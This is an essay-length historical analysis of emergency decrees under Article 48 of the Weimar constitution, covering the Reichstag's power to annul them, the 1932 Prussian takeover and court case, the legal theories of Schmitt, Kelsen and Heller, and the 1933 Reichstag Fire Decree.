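Once the Reichstag is dissolved, nobody can annul a decree, so the president loses nothing by issuing it again at step 5. This gives him good reason to dissolve the Reichstag at step 4, since he keeps the decree for at least some months and his own office is not at stake in the election. A party that dislikes the decree must therefore expect at step 3 that annulling it will bring an election without getting rid of the decree. If the party also expects the next Reichstag to be worse for it, it should let the decree stand. The government can foresee this, so it has little reason to bargain over the original bill.

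A party may hope that the president will give way. Suppose it estimates the harm from the decree at C, the further harm from a worse Reichstag at L, and the probability that he will give way at p. If the party lets the decree stand, the harm is C. If it annuls the decree, there is no harm if he gives way, but the harm is C + L if he dissolves the Reichstag. The party should therefore annul the decree only if pC is greater than (1 − p)L. If a worse Reichstag would do three times as much harm as the decree, the party would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that the president would give way.

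L is negative for a party that expects to gain from an election, so that party should vote for annulment whatever it thinks the president will do. The Reichstag's main check on the president therefore appealed most to the Nazis and Communists, who wanted to end the republic, while the parties that wanted to keep it had the most to lose from annulling a decree.

The Social Democrats used the Reichstag's power to repeal emergency decrees in July 1930. They may have doubted that Brüning would carry out his threat to dissolve the Reichstag, and as the largest party, having gained seats in 1928, they had less reason to fear the voters. They also had a principle to defend. After the September election, they knew that Hindenburg would dissolve the Reichstag and how much damage an election could do.

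The constitution allowed up to ninety days between the dissolution of one Reichstag and the first sitting of the next, and governments used nearly all of that time.

| Dissolution | Election | First sitting | Days without a sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 1930 | 14 September 1930 | 13 October 1930 | 87 |
| 4 June 1932 | 31 July 1932 | 30 August 1932 | 87 |
| 12 September 1932 | 6 November 1932 | 6 December 1932 | 85 |

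The deadlines did not limit how often a president could dissolve the Reichstag. A president who cited a new reason each time could dissolve every Reichstag on the day it met, leaving about four sittings a year. In practice, the Reichstag sat twice in the 185 days between 4 June and 6 December 1932.

### The Social Democrats' toleration of Brüning

The Reichstag elected in September 1930 could have annulled any of Brüning's decrees. The Nazis, Communists and Hugenberg's Nationalists together had 225 of its 577 seats, and the Social Democrats' 143 would have given them a large majority. The Social Democrats instead voted against annulment and motions of no confidence, a policy that became known as toleration.

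Its first large test was a decree of 1 December 1930, a programme of spending cuts and financial reforms. All three opposition parties moved to annul it. On 6 December the Reichstag rejected their motions by 292 votes to 254, so the Social Democrats' votes were decisive. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930*, which follows the historian Heinrich August Winkler, attributes their votes to fear that annulment would lead to another dissolution. At the next sitting the Reichstag also rejected the motions against the decree of 26 July, which had replaced the measures it annulled that summer at the Social Democrats' request.

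The same pattern continued for as long as Brüning governed. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, the index entry for this Reichstag, lists the roll calls. In a single sitting in October 1931, the Reichstag refused by 334 to 233 to annul the economic decree of 5 June, which had been in force for over four months. It also refused by 321 to 237 to annul an August decree on the budgets of Länder and municipalities, and by 302 to 246 to annul a decree that was ten days old. In early 1932 it voted 289 to 252 to send the motions against the decree of 8 December 1931 to a committee.

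One would expect all this from the sequence of moves, but fear of an election was not the Social Democrats' only motive. They governed Prussia in coalition with Brüning's Centre Party, and bringing him down would have put that coalition at risk. They also negotiated a concession in the December decree, which exempted the unemployed from a health insurance charge. The Reichstag's largest party could therefore still influence the law, though it did so in private talks with the chancellor, where it had little bargaining power because Brüning knew how little it wanted an election.

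The form of the decrees further weakened the Reichstag, which could not amend them under paragraph 3. To replace a clause it disliked with one of its own, it needed an ordinary statute, and so a majority that agreed on what the clause should say. According to Dominion's *German Finance* (1930), a New Zealand newspaper report, the decree of 1 December combined 26 laws and the Reichstag could only accept or reject it. This slightly overstates the restriction, because deputies later moved to annul single parts of decrees, such as the chapter on special courts in the decree of October 1931. The majority rejected these motions too, but the Reichstag did vote on them.

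### What the decrees regulated

Eberhard Kolb's standard history *Die Weimarer Republik* gives the number of days the Reichstag sat in 1930 and 1932. The table below combines his figures with those usually cited alongside them.

| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which the Reichstag sat | 94 | 41 | 13 |
| Laws passed by the Reichstag | 98 | 34 | 5 |
| Decrees under Article 48 | 5 | 44 | 60 |

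The bottom row counts only the president's decrees, not those that Länder governments issued under paragraph 4. Its figures for 1930 and 1931 can be checked against the Reichstag's index. The new Reichstag's index lists three decrees for 1930, and adding the two that the old Reichstag annulled in July makes five. The index lists 42 for 1931, two fewer than the table, probably because decrees published together can be counted in different ways.

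The row is a rough measure of how much lawmaking had moved to the president. One of the five decrees of 1930 contained 26 laws, while two of the 42 decrees of 1931 only repealed earlier ones. One of those two, in March 1931, ended seven measures from 1923 and 1924, on subjects such as the delivery of foreign assets and the minting of small coins. These measures had no end date and had remained law for six years or more.

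Judging by their titles, 37 of the 42 decrees of 1931 dealt at least partly with the economy, public finance or labour disputes. More than half date from July and August, during a banking crisis. When the Darmstädter und Nationalbank, one of the largest banks, failed on 13 July, Hindenburg issued one decree about the bank and another temporarily closing all banks. Within three weeks he also issued decrees on payments, capital flight, a fee for travelling abroad, stock exchange business and foreign currency. The Reichstag had adjourned itself in March and did not meet again until October.

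The case for acting by decree was strong here, because a run on the banks had to be stopped faster than a bill could pass three readings. When the Reichstag returned, its majority did not object. A threat to public order is harder to find behind the decree of November 1931 on the showing of foreign films, or the one of January 1932 on fertiliser and seed for the spring. German teachers of constitutional law discussed the practice at one of their meetings in these years and gave the press a statement, which *Tagung der Staatsrechtslehrer* quotes. They urged the governments of the Reich and the Länder to be stricter about keeping emergency decrees free of provisions that had no connection, even an indirect one, with public safety or the distress of the time. By this time the lawyers no longer disputed that a decree could make law, and their request was mild compared with the arguments at Jena.

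Other decrees concerned public order in the usual sense. Those of March and July 1931 targeted "political excesses" and the press, and the October decree set up special courts. On 13 April 1932 Hindenburg banned the Nazis' paramilitary organisations, the SA and SS, and three weeks later he dissolved the Communist freethinkers' associations.

Control over the budget, one of parliament's oldest powers, also passed to the president. When the government decreed a budget in July 1930, it still presented it as provisional, for the next Reichstag to adopt properly. A decree of 29 March 1932 authorised the Reich's revenue and spending for three months, and another of 30 June did the same for the financial year. Both were titled as orders on the administration of income and expenditure.

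### Brüning's dismissal and the sitting of 12 September 1932

Hindenburg demanded Brüning's resignation on 29 May 1932, although the Reichstag had never voted the chancellor out. A few weeks earlier, Hindenburg had won a second term as president with the votes of Brüning's supporters, including the Social Democrats. The immediate cause of the break was a plan to settle farmers on land east of the Elbe. General Kurt von Schleicher, an adviser to the president, was behind the quarrel. He wanted a more authoritarian cabinet with Nazi support and regarded the ban on the SA as an obstacle. The Social Democrats had protected Brüning in the Reichstag for twenty months, but they could not keep him in office once the president stopped signing his decrees.

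His successor, Franz von Papen, took office on 1 June with a cabinet made up largely of noblemen, and only the Nationalists agreed to tolerate it. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag three days later, before it could vote on the new government. *Ausnahmezustand*, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index entry for the Reichstag elected that July, lists sixteen decrees between 14 June and 4 September. They cut unemployment relief, dealt with political violence and, on 20 July, placed the government of Prussia under Papen's control.

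The election of 31 July gave the Nazis 230 seats and the Communists 89, together more than half of the 608. This was enough to annul any decree, though the two parties could not govern together. Toleration had worked because a majority of the Reichstag preferred a decree to an election, and Papen had no such majority. His government prepared to dissolve the Reichstag again. According to an agency message in Papers Past's *German Reichstag*, the *Frankfurter Zeitung* reported on 23 August a decision to dissolve it as soon as it met, to avoid a defeat by 570 votes to 39. JTA's *Nazi-Centre Coalition Reported at Eleventh Hour as Reichstag Opens* reported that on 30 August, the day the deputies first assembled, Hindenburg signed a dissolution order at his estate in Neudeck for Papen to use at his discretion.

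On 4 September 1932, while Papen was chancellor, Hindenburg signed a decree that gave businesses tax vouchers to encourage them to invest. A second decree, on 5 September, let employers who hired more workers cut pay by up to 20 per cent for the 31st to 40th hours of the week. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1932* credits the two decrees with noticeable growth but notes that they mainly served business.

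The Reichstag met for its second sitting at three in the afternoon of 12 September, with Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi, in the chair. Before the agenda began, the Communist Ernst Torgler moved that the house vote immediately on annulling the decrees. The motion surprised Papen. By the time he rose to read out the dissolution order, Göring had opened the vote, and he ignored the chancellor's request to speak. *Der Verlauf der Reichstagssitzung*, a German newspaper report of the next day, describes how Papen handed Göring the order and left with the whole cabinet. Göring continued the vote.

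The official result of the Reichstag vote was 512 to 42, with five abstentions and one invalid ballot. Later accounts often give 513 to 32, a figure that appeared in the first press reports, including the Hokitika Guardian's (1932). The Reichstag's index records the vote under Torgler's motion to annul the decree of 4 September, though many accounts describe it as a vote of no confidence.

Göring declared the dissolution void because it came from a government that the Reichstag had just overthrown, and the Nazis threatened to go to court. Their argument was weak because Papen had delivered the order before the vote ended, so the Reichstag was already dissolved and its vote could not count. The newspaper drew this conclusion the next day, and Weimarer Republik e.V. agrees. The decree of 4 September therefore stayed in force, although more than nine in ten of the deputies present had voted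 against it.

In July 1930 Hindenburg at least let the Reichstag annul his decrees before he dissolved it. Two years later the dissolution order was ready before the decree was even written, and Papen came within a few minutes of preventing the Reichstag from voting at all.

### The plans to postpone elections

After a dissolution, an election still had to follow within sixty days, and no election was likely to give Papen a majority. In late August he and his ministers had therefore discussed with Hindenburg whether to postpone the next one beyond the legal limit. Supporters argued that the president's duty to preserve the state came before a deadline in Article 25. Even Carl Schmitt, who read Article 48 broadly, had ruled out such a postponement in 1924.

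After the defeat of 12 September, the cabinet kept to the deadline and set the election for 6 November. Shortly before the vote, in a radio speech printed in *A Final Appeal* (Papen, 1932), the chancellor promised to eliminate the results of "party rule" and to complete his work by reforming the constitution. The Nazis lost seats, but they and the Communists together still had enough votes to annul any decree.

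Papen then returned to the plan in a harsher form, proposing to postpone elections indefinitely and suppress the opposition by force. Hindenburg was not firmly against this, but Schleicher, by now the minister responsible for the army, firmly opposed it because he doubted that the army could contain the uprising that might follow. Hindenburg took Schleicher's advice and appointed him chancellor in place of Papen on 3 December.

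The new Reichstag sat from 6 to 9 December and let Schleicher's government survive, but he could expect a vote of no confidence when it returned in the new year. He tried and failed to win over trade unions and some of the Nazis. In mid-January he asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag without an early election, much the same thing he had helped to deny Papen. Hindenburg refused and told him to find a solution with the existing Reichstag, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January 1933.

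## The removal of the Prussian government and the court case it led to, 1932

On 20 July 1932 Papen used one of the sixteen decrees that Hindenburg signed for him that summer to make himself Reich commissioner for Prussia and dismiss its ministers. Ebert had authorised a similar takeover in Saxony in 1923, but Saxony was far smaller and nobody took the matter to court. Prussia sued, so the Staatsgerichtshof, the court for disputes between the Reich and the Länder, had to rule on how far the powers in Article 48 extended.

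Prussia held almost two thirds of Germany's people and territory, and its capital, Berlin, was also the capital of the Reich. Dyzenhaus considers this a grave weakness of the federal system, because the framers had kept Prussia whole and left politicians to deal with the imbalance. Prussia also ran its own police, which had been restraining the Nazis. Both the Nazis and the national government, which had hardly any support in the Reichstag, had much to gain from controlling that force.

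The coalition that governed Prussia had lost its majority by then. Its leader, Otto Braun, was a Social Democrat who governed with the Centre Party, and both parties expected the Nazis to come first in the state election of 24 April 1932. On 12 April the coalition changed the Prussian parliament's rules of procedure so that a candidate for minister-president always needed more than half the votes. Previously, a candidate could win with fewer if the first ballot failed. In the new parliament the Nazis and the Nationalists had about 200 seats, the Social Democrats and the Centre 160, and the Communists 57. A Nazi would probably have won under the old rule, but nobody could win under the new one because the Communists would support neither side. Braun's government resigned and, as Prussian law provided, stayed on as a caretaker until parliament elected a successor.

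The change was lawful, and a real majority could still elect a new government. But a coalition that expected to lose the election had made the change twelve days before it, and the Reich's lawyers used this against Prussia in October.

### From the lifting of the SA ban to 20 July

According to Vinx in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Brüning's government had banned the SA in April because the interior ministers of the Länder demanded it. Papen's government lifted the ban on 14 June, hoping that the Nazis would tolerate the new cabinet in return. The Communists' paramilitary organisation, the Red Front, had been illegal since 1929 and remained so. A decree of 28 June forbade the Länder to ban the SA themselves. The Prussian police, who had been stopping SA marches a few weeks earlier, now had to allow them.

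Street battles between Nazis and Communists followed, killing 99 people and wounding more than a thousand. On 17 July the SA marched through working-class districts of Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, and seventeen people died. The next day the police acted more forcefully against a Nazi rally in Königsberg, and Nazi leaders complained to Papen.

Papen had obtained his decree from Hindenburg on 14 July, three days before the deaths in Altona, so they cannot have been the reason for it. He kept it until he had an occasion to use it. The reason given to Hindenburg was that Prussia's Social Democrats meant to conspire with the Communists against the Nazis, which Dyzenhaus calls a wholly contrived pretext. On 20 July Papen's government also accused Prussia of failing to stop conditions of civil war. Papen replaced the head of the Berlin police and removed Social Democrats from the top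 of the administration. A second decree gave executive power to Schleicher, the army minister.

The men who declared this emergency had helped to cause it, but it is less clear how far they meant to. Dyzenhaus thinks that Schleicher planned the disorder as an excuse to deal first with the left and then with the Nazis. Vinx says only that Papen's government was as responsible for the breakdown as Prussia's. The dates fit both accounts, because the cabinet could have lifted the ban merely to please the Nazis and then exploited the violence. On either account, Papen could have tried a milder remedy, either restoring the ban he had lifted five weeks earlier or letting Prussia impose its own.

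Papen took over the whole Prussian administration, including ministries that had nothing to do with public order. Taking over only the police would have been less drastic. Brüning had considered doing that, partly to keep the police out of Nazi hands, and some Prussian ministers did not oppose the idea in principle.

The Papen government's later conduct also makes its concern for order hard to believe. After an emergency decree introduced the death penalty for political terror, Nazis murdered a Communist with particular brutality. Hitler publicly applauded the killers, and on 2 September the government commuted their death sentences to life imprisonment.

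### Prussia goes to court

The Prussian ministers considered armed resistance but decided against it because they expected to lose and were committed to legal means. Arnold Brecht, who led their case, later wrote that they had wanted to force Hindenburg back within constitutional bounds.

They first asked for an injunction to keep Papen out of office until the court had decided. On 25 July the court refused, because an injunction would have pre-empted its final decision. This left Papen in control of Prussia for three months, during which he dismissed and appointed civil servants and named Prussian representatives to the Reichsrat.

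Bavaria and Baden joined the suit. Like Prussia, both had caretaker governments, so they had reason to fear the same treatment. The dismissed ministers and the two Prussian coalition parties also applied to the court, which heard arguments for six days in October.

The court's earlier rulings gave little guidance. It had described paragraph 2 as an independent grant of power that let the president act even in matters the constitution reserved to the Länder. It had left him to decide, "in principle", whether there was an emergency and what to do about it. In a case from Mecklenburg-Strelitz, a small northern Land, it had even allowed an emergency measure to merge one municipality permanently into another.

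It came closest to a standard in December 1931, in a dispute over drinks taxes that Saxony had raised under Brüning's decree of July 1930. The judges named three conditions for an emergency decree:

- There had to be a serious disturbance or threat, which could be economic.
- The measures had to suit the aim of restoring order.
- The measures had to be temporary.

The court had already applied these conditions to decrees by Land governments. It said they might apply to the president too, but did not decide the question because Brüning's decree met them. Caldwell points out that in 1932 it was still unclear whether the court claimed any power to review a president's emergency decrees.

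### The judgment of 25 October

Erwin Bumke, the court's conservative president, read out the decision and a summary of the reasons, which the Kemberger Zeitung's *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932) reproduced two days later. The judges first accepted that the dismissed ministers could represent Prussia, so the Reich could not win simply by arguing that Papen's commissioners were now Prussia's government. But they mostly refused to say in general terms what a president could never do under Article 48. They held that the Länder's interest in knowing this was political and did not amount to a legal dispute.

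Under paragraph 1 the president could act only if Prussia had failed in its duties to the Reich. The judges examined the Reich government's evidence for themselves and rejected this part of its case completely. Some of the evidence concerned subordinate officials, for whom Prussia was not answerable under this paragraph. Individual Social Democrats had talked to Communists, but nothing showed that the Social Democratic party depended on the Communists. Severing, the Prussian interior minister, had criticised the Reich's policy without breaching his duty. The changed rules of procedure did not breach any duty to the Reich either.

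Paragraph 2 required only that public order was seriously disturbed or threatened. The judges thought this condition was so obviously met that they again avoided saying whether they had the right to check it. They held that, given the danger, the president could reasonably conclude that he needed to bring all the state power of the Reich and Prussia, not just the police, under single control. Prussia had objected that the Reich's own policy was partly to blame for the disorder. The court answered that this would make no difference even if it were true.

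That answer has some merit. Somebody has to stop people shooting at each other in the street, and it would be odd to forbid the national government to help because it was at fault. But this justifies only the measures that would still have been necessary once the government had undone its own part in the disorder, and the court did not ask which those were. Under its ruling, a government could lift restrictions on a violent movement and then cite the resulting deaths as grounds for taking over a Land.

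Some later summaries blame Prussia for the disorder. Herlinde Pauer-Studer, for example, writes in JUSTICE (2021) that the court ruled that Prussia had failed to guarantee public security. The reasons Bumke read out contain no such finding, and the judges had just cleared Prussia of any breach of duty.

Prussia also alleged that Papen had arranged the takeover with the Nazis beforehand. The judges found this unproved and added that proof would not have helped Prussia's case, because a government could make such a deal and still aim to restore order. They also saw no abuse in the Reich's intervening only in Prussia, although order had broken down elsewhere too. Caldwell notes that Prussia's lawyers failed to ask whether Papen was using emergency powers to make the constitution more authoritarian, an argument his radio speeches would have supported.

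Finally, the plaintiffs objected that Papen had removed every minister, not just the two responsible for public order. The court left the extent of the measures to the president and held that Papen, as commissioner, answered only to him.

Papen had at first treated the dismissals as final, addressing Braun in a letter as a former minister-president. The court allowed only a temporary transfer of the ministers' powers, but set no end date. It held that a decree could not override a Land's right to its own parliamentary government under Article 17 or its representation in the Reichsrat under Article 63. Papen therefore could not represent Prussia in the Reichsrat or the Reichstag, before the Prussian parliament or in dealings with other Länder. According to Caldwell, the ruling was the first in which a high court set an absolute limit on the president's powers under paragraph 2.

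Prussia now had two governments. The commissioners ran the police and the ministries, while Braun's ministers represented the Land without administering it. Kemberger Zeitung imagined an official sending a district administrator orders from Franz Bracht, who was acting for Papen, then contradicting them in parliament an hour later on Severing's instructions. The judges also expected friction, and observed that if the old ministers caused it in breach of their duty, the president could still use paragraph 1 against them.

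Both sides claimed to have won. The national government said that the ruling fully confirmed the decree. It also denied ever claiming to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, which is hard to reconcile with Papen's appointments there. Brecht welcomed the judgment, as did Hans Nawiasky, who had represented Bavaria. A British commentator, in The Spectator's *German Election Prospects* (1932), took the judgment as a sign that even Article 48 had limits. But Papen refused to let the old ministers back into their offices, and the commissioners carried on as before, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *October 1932*.

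### Schmitt's political guardian

Carl Schmitt, by now Schleicher's chief legal adviser, was one of five lawyers who appeared for the Reich. In a 1921 book on dictatorship, he had distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator has authority from an existing constitution and suspends some of its rules to restore normal conditions. A sovereign dictator sets the constitution aside to create a new one.

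In 1922 Schmitt opened *Political Theology* with his best-known sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Ulrich Preuß, a law professor, explains Schmitt's reasoning in Meierhenrich and Simons's *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt* (2016). Legal rules only make sense in a normal situation, which they cannot create themselves. Somebody must decide whether that situation exists, and only a person with the means to restore it can make the decision effective. Preuß thinks this reversed the earlier theory, in which the dictator restored a normality defined by the constitution, because the dictator now decided what was normal.

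In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt argued against giving courts the last word on the constitution. The Marxist theorist Karl Korsch called the book thoughtful and well researched (Korsch 1932). Schmitt returned to the subject in his closing speech at Leipzig, translated as *Prussia contra Reich* (Schmitt 1932). He accepted that the court was the constitution's guardian in judicial matters, but said that a constitution also needed political decisions, and that the president was its guardian in those. He argued that once the president had lawfully appointed a commissioner, the old ministers could no longer invoke Prussia's independence. He compared them to a fox in charge of a henhouse, which could hardly resist removal by appealing to the autonomy of the garden.

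Brecht had quoted Schmitt's own warning, written earlier in 1932, that a parliamentary democracy was suicidal if it gave an equal chance of power to parties that wanted to destroy it. Brecht argued that Prussia had acted on this warning by using every lawful means to keep the Nazis out of power. Schmitt replied that the real question was who should decide which party was the enemy of the state. He argued that a party to the conflict would decide in its own interest, so the decision belonged to an independent government.

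The reply has some force against a coalition that had rewritten the rules shortly before an election it expected to lose. It has at least as much force against Papen. He had almost no party behind him in the Reichstag, but he was not impartial, because his cabinet was seeking the Nazis' support and took over its opponents' main stronghold.

Schmitt's argument about who could speak for Prussia was also circular, as Dyzenhaus observes, because the ministers had lost that right only if the decree was valid, which they were disputing in court. Hermann Heller, who represented the Prussian Social Democrats, told the judges that the Reich's argument left nothing of the constitution except Article 48. Schmitt mentioned "certain boundaries" to the president's discretion, but if only the president could decide political questions, nobody else could enforce those boundaries.

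The court did not accept the theory, since it heard the ministers and examined the claim under paragraph 1 on its merits. Schmitt objected even to this, and wrote in 1933 that the Staatsgerichtshof had given power to forces that intended to destroy the state.

### Kelsen's objections to the ruling

Hans Kelsen, a democrat who taught law at Cologne, had helped to create Austria's constitutional court and sat on it from 1920 to 1929. In *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication* (Kelsen 1929) he defended such courts as a judicial guarantee of the constitution. According to Vinx, Kelsen argued that every official act applies a higher rule and also involves some choice. A judge applies a statute, and a parliament or government applies the constitution. The higher authority has more freedom, but only by degree. Nobody doubts that courts should review the acts of minor officials,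 so Kelsen saw no good reason to exempt those at the top. He argued that the constitution remains second-rate law if no court can annul breaches of it.

Kelsen had warned that Schmitt's theory would end in an "apotheosis" of Article 48, with parliamentary democracy itself regarded as the source of every threat to public order. He took no part in the Leipzig trial, but he wrote a detailed analysis of the judgment soon afterwards and concluded that it contradicted itself. The judges had upheld only some of the constitutional limits on the president. They let him take over a Land's internal affairs but not the powers that secured its independence within the Reich, and Kelsen found no basis for this distinction in the constitution. The distinction also could not work in practice, because ministers could not exercise the powers left to them while the president's appointees controlled all their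 officials.

He also objected to the judgment's wording, which upheld the decree "so far as" it respected certain limits, without naming any part of it as void. He thought this made the judgment too unclear to oblige the president, who had to carry it out, to do anything.

Kelsen blamed the constitution rather than concluding that the court should have annulled the decree. The constitution provided no properly equipped constitutional court, and the statute promised in paragraph 5 of Article 48 had still not been passed. Without that statute, he thought, a broad reading of the article was as defensible as a narrow one, even if the broad reading turned Germany into a unitary state. He also saw an advantage in the president's reading over the court's compromise, because it left Prussia with an administration that could function.

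Dyzenhaus regards this as the failure of Kelsen's legal theory. Kelsen held that judges should restrain a president, but he could not give this court a legal reason to do so. Vinx puts more weight on Kelsen's complaint that the judges deferred too much to the president, and on his belief that a proper constitutional court would have avoided the confusion. Such a court could have annulled the decree without relying on Hindenburg to carry out its judgment. But it would still have had no definition of an emergency, and judges who agreed with Papen could have upheld the whole decree in clear terms.

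### Heller's substantive limits

Heller thought the court could rule without the missing statute, because the statute would have spelled out principles that already bound the president. He argued that a constitution cannot grant an unlimited power, because such a power could abolish that constitution. In his view, emergency measures were valid only if they aimed at a return to normal constitutional government, which in Germany meant parliamentary democracy.

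Dyzenhaus, who sides with Heller, uses this test to separate Ebert's emergency decrees from those of 1932. Ebert wanted to give parliamentary democracy time to take root, whereas Schleicher and Schmitt regarded its continued existence as the emergency. The distinction is fair as a judgement of aims, but it would not settle every case, since Ebert's removal of the Saxon ministers is hard to defend even if his aims were good.

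Bumke asked Heller in court whether he denied that public order had been disturbed in Prussia. Heller replied that order had been disturbed in Germany constantly since 1914, so a disturbance alone could not be enough. He argued that the judges had to ask whether this one was grave enough to justify abolishing a government when the Reich had not done so in any other Land, and above all whether Prussia had been willing and able to deal with it. He said that Prussia had been, and had done better than the commissioner did afterwards. He concluded that if Prussia had fulfilled its duty under paragraph 1, there were no grounds for intervention under paragraph 2.

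That last step goes too far, because a government can do its duty and still lose control of the streets. It may then need the Reich to provide more police, send troops or ban the SA again, but none of these requires removing every minister. The judges could have reached this result without adopting Heller's theory of law, by applying their own condition from 1931 that measures must suit their aim.

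Critics could also object that Heller gave judges great power. He admitted that people disagree about what basic legal principles require, and until 1930 he had been hostile to judicial review. On one interpretation, he changed his mind only because the Reichstag could no longer control emergency decrees itself. Dyzenhaus believes that the grounds for review were in Heller's work all along. Even if the first interpretation is right, Heller's reason was respectable, since on 20 July there was no Reichstag to annul the decree.

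Heller did not help his case in the courtroom. He was often sarcastic and angry, and Bumke rebuked him for his opening attack on Papen and Hitler. He warned the judges that if they upheld the takeover, they would in effect be treating Social Democrats in government as a threat to public order.

### Whether a different ruling would have mattered

The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher called the judgment a tragedy, but Caldwell doubts that anyone could have expected a better one. German high courts traditionally refused to review the executive's discretion, and conservative judges were unlikely to hand a victory to the Social Democrats of "Red Prussia". Many of their colleagues thought the judges had already gone too far. Heinrich Triepel, who had chaired the conference at Jena in 1924, condemned the ruling as largely incorrect because the court had replaced the president's judgment of Prussia's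 conduct with its own.

Dyzenhaus concedes that a different ruling in October might have had little direct effect, because the three months before it had been more than enough to destroy Prussia's republican institutions. When Hitler became chancellor, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner in Prussia. Vinx repeats the Nazi propaganda chief Joseph Goebbels's joke that Papen had purged the state of democrats so carefully that there was nothing left for the Nazis to do.

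On the other side, Dyzenhaus argues that a clear ruling against the decree would have damaged the appearance of legality that Papen, Schleicher and Hindenburg all wanted to keep. He cites Bracher's view that Hitler's own seizure of power would then have looked more dubious. He also cites Hans Mommsen, another historian of the republic, who remarked that "the decision" blocked the cabinet's way to an open coup. Mommsen could mean either the judgment or Prussia's choice to go to court. Both historians believed that courts and other institutions could still have changed the course of events by standing up for democracy at any time before Hitler took power. Dyzenhaus acknowledges that others dispute this.

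Hindenburg's behaviour gives the argument some support. He kept to the election deadline in September, and in January 1933 he refused to let Schleicher ignore it, so he might have hesitated to defy a court that had clearly ruled against him. But he could also have obeyed the judgment and signed a narrower decree that left the Prussian police under Papen.

An injunction in July would probably have had more effect than any judgment in October, because Papen had been in control for only five days and most of Prussia's officials and police commanders were still in place. The judges treated an injunction as a premature decision, but refusing one also affected the outcome, because it let Papen replace those officials while the case was pending.

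## The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act, 1933

Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, two days after Schleicher resigned. The only other Nazis in the cabinet were Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, and Hermann Göring, who also took charge of the Prussian interior ministry, which gave him the largest police force in Germany. Papen became vice-chancellor and expected that he and the other conservatives would control Hitler. On 1 February Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again and called an election for 5 March.

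Three days later he signed an emergency decree on the press and public meetings. Its text is in the University of Bern's *Ordinance of the President to Protect the German Nation*. Police could break up a political meeting if people there insulted the state's institutions or leading officials. The authorities could ban a newspaper for encouraging a general strike, or for printing "obviously incorrect" news that might endanger vital interests of the state. They could also stop parties from collecting money in the street. Most of these powers went to Land authorities and local police, so in Prussia Göring decided how to use them against his electoral opponents.

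Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, trace most of the decree to a draft that Papen's government wrote during the Berlin transport strike of November 1932 and then shelved. The decree also kept some legal remedies. If Frick asked a Land to ban a newspaper, for example, the Land could still take the matter to the Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court. On 6 February a further decree took away the powers that the Staatsgerichtshof had left to Prussia's ministers in October 1932.

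### The fire and the two cabinet meetings

Shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February, the Reichstag building caught fire. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch labourer, inside. Historians have argued ever since about whether he acted alone. Martin Broszat, a historian of the Nazi state, warned in 1960 that the decisive event of those days was the decree of 28 February, not the arson.

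The arrests began before the Reichstag Fire Decree was issued. Hitler, Göring, Frick and others conferred at the Reichstag building until about eleven, and an order then went out to arrest all Communist deputies and officials and to ban the party's newspapers. At first the police relied on the earlier decree of 4 February. Ludwig Grauert, who ran the police department in the Prussian interior ministry, later said that he had proposed a new emergency decree that night, apparently to give the arrests a legal basis.

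Frick's ministry was able to have a draft ready for the cabinet by late the next morning because it had models to copy. In 1919 the justice ministry had written a standard decree for a state of emergency, and Ebert's ministers had combined its parts as they needed them. Frick told the cabinet that he had first thought of extending the decree of 4 February, but had then modelled the draft on the one of 20 July 1932. The July decree had put Berlin and Brandenburg under military control for just under a week, while Papen removed the Prussian government.

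According to the brief minutes, most of the discussion was about paragraph 2, which in Frick's draft let the interior minister take over the powers of a Land government. Papen objected that the southern Länder would resist. In the afternoon he proposed that the president should decide when such a takeover was necessary, and he warned that Bavaria might otherwise proclaim its crown prince king. The army minister, Werner von Blomberg, did not share this fear. Papen dropped the proposal and asked only that the paragraph name the "Reich government" instead of the interior minister, and Frick agreed.

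Raithel and Strenge think Papen vaguely hoped to keep some influence this way, as a member of that government. His first proposal would have done more by preventing the cabinet from deciding on its own authority that a Land had failed to keep order.

Hindenburg signed the decree that evening, and no record of his reasons survives. Otto Meissner, who ran his office, later defended the signature by pointing to similar decrees Ebert had issued. When Bavaria's minister-president, Heinrich Held, telegraphed a protest, Hindenburg replied, perhaps sincerely, that he intended only a special decree against Communist agitation, not a state of emergency for the whole Reich.

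### The text of 28 February

The Reichstag Fire Decree opens by citing paragraph 2 of Article 48 and gives its purpose as defence against Communist violence (*Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*, translated in German History in Documents and Images). Earlier decrees of this breadth aimed to restore public safety and order and did not name a party.

Paragraph 1 of the decree suspended all seven rights on Article 48's list "until further notice". Its wording matches the standard decree of 1919, and more than a dozen of Ebert's decrees had contained the same clause by 1921, though historians often quote it as the most shocking part of the 1933 decree. Most of Ebert's versions also included "until further notice", although Article 48 allowed only a temporary suspension. UPI's *Germany gets martial law, constitutional safeguards suspended* (1933), an American agency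 report of the same night, quoted the restrictions as lasting "until Communism no longer is a menace". The decree contained no such condition and gave nobody the task of deciding when the danger had passed.

The loss of personal liberty had the worst consequences. Article 114 of the constitution, which prosecutors read out at Nuremberg (transcript reproduced by PHDN), gave prisoners a right to object to their detention. When Ebert suspended it, his early decrees replaced it with a wartime statute of 1916, which required a judge to hear the prisoner by the day after the arrest and let the prisoner call a lawyer at any time and complain to a higher body. Ebert's decree of 11 April 1920 assigned these complaints to a committee of seven, at least four of them qualified to be judges. It also let newspapers appeal against a ban to a committee chosen by the Reichsrat. The decree of February 1933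 had none of these protections.

Earlier emergency decrees had also omitted the statute. Ebert left it out of his decree of September 1923 and added it only three months later, after many complaints and a motion by the Social Democrats in the Reichstag. Papen left it out of the Berlin decree as well. Arnold Brecht, who had helped to draft emergency decrees in the 1920s, was therefore wrong when he wrote in 1944 that the 1933 omission was the first since 1916, a claim many historians repeated. But in 1923 there was a Reichstag whose members could press the government to add the statute.

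| | 26 September 1923 | 20 July 1932 | 28 February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Whole Reich | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole Reich |
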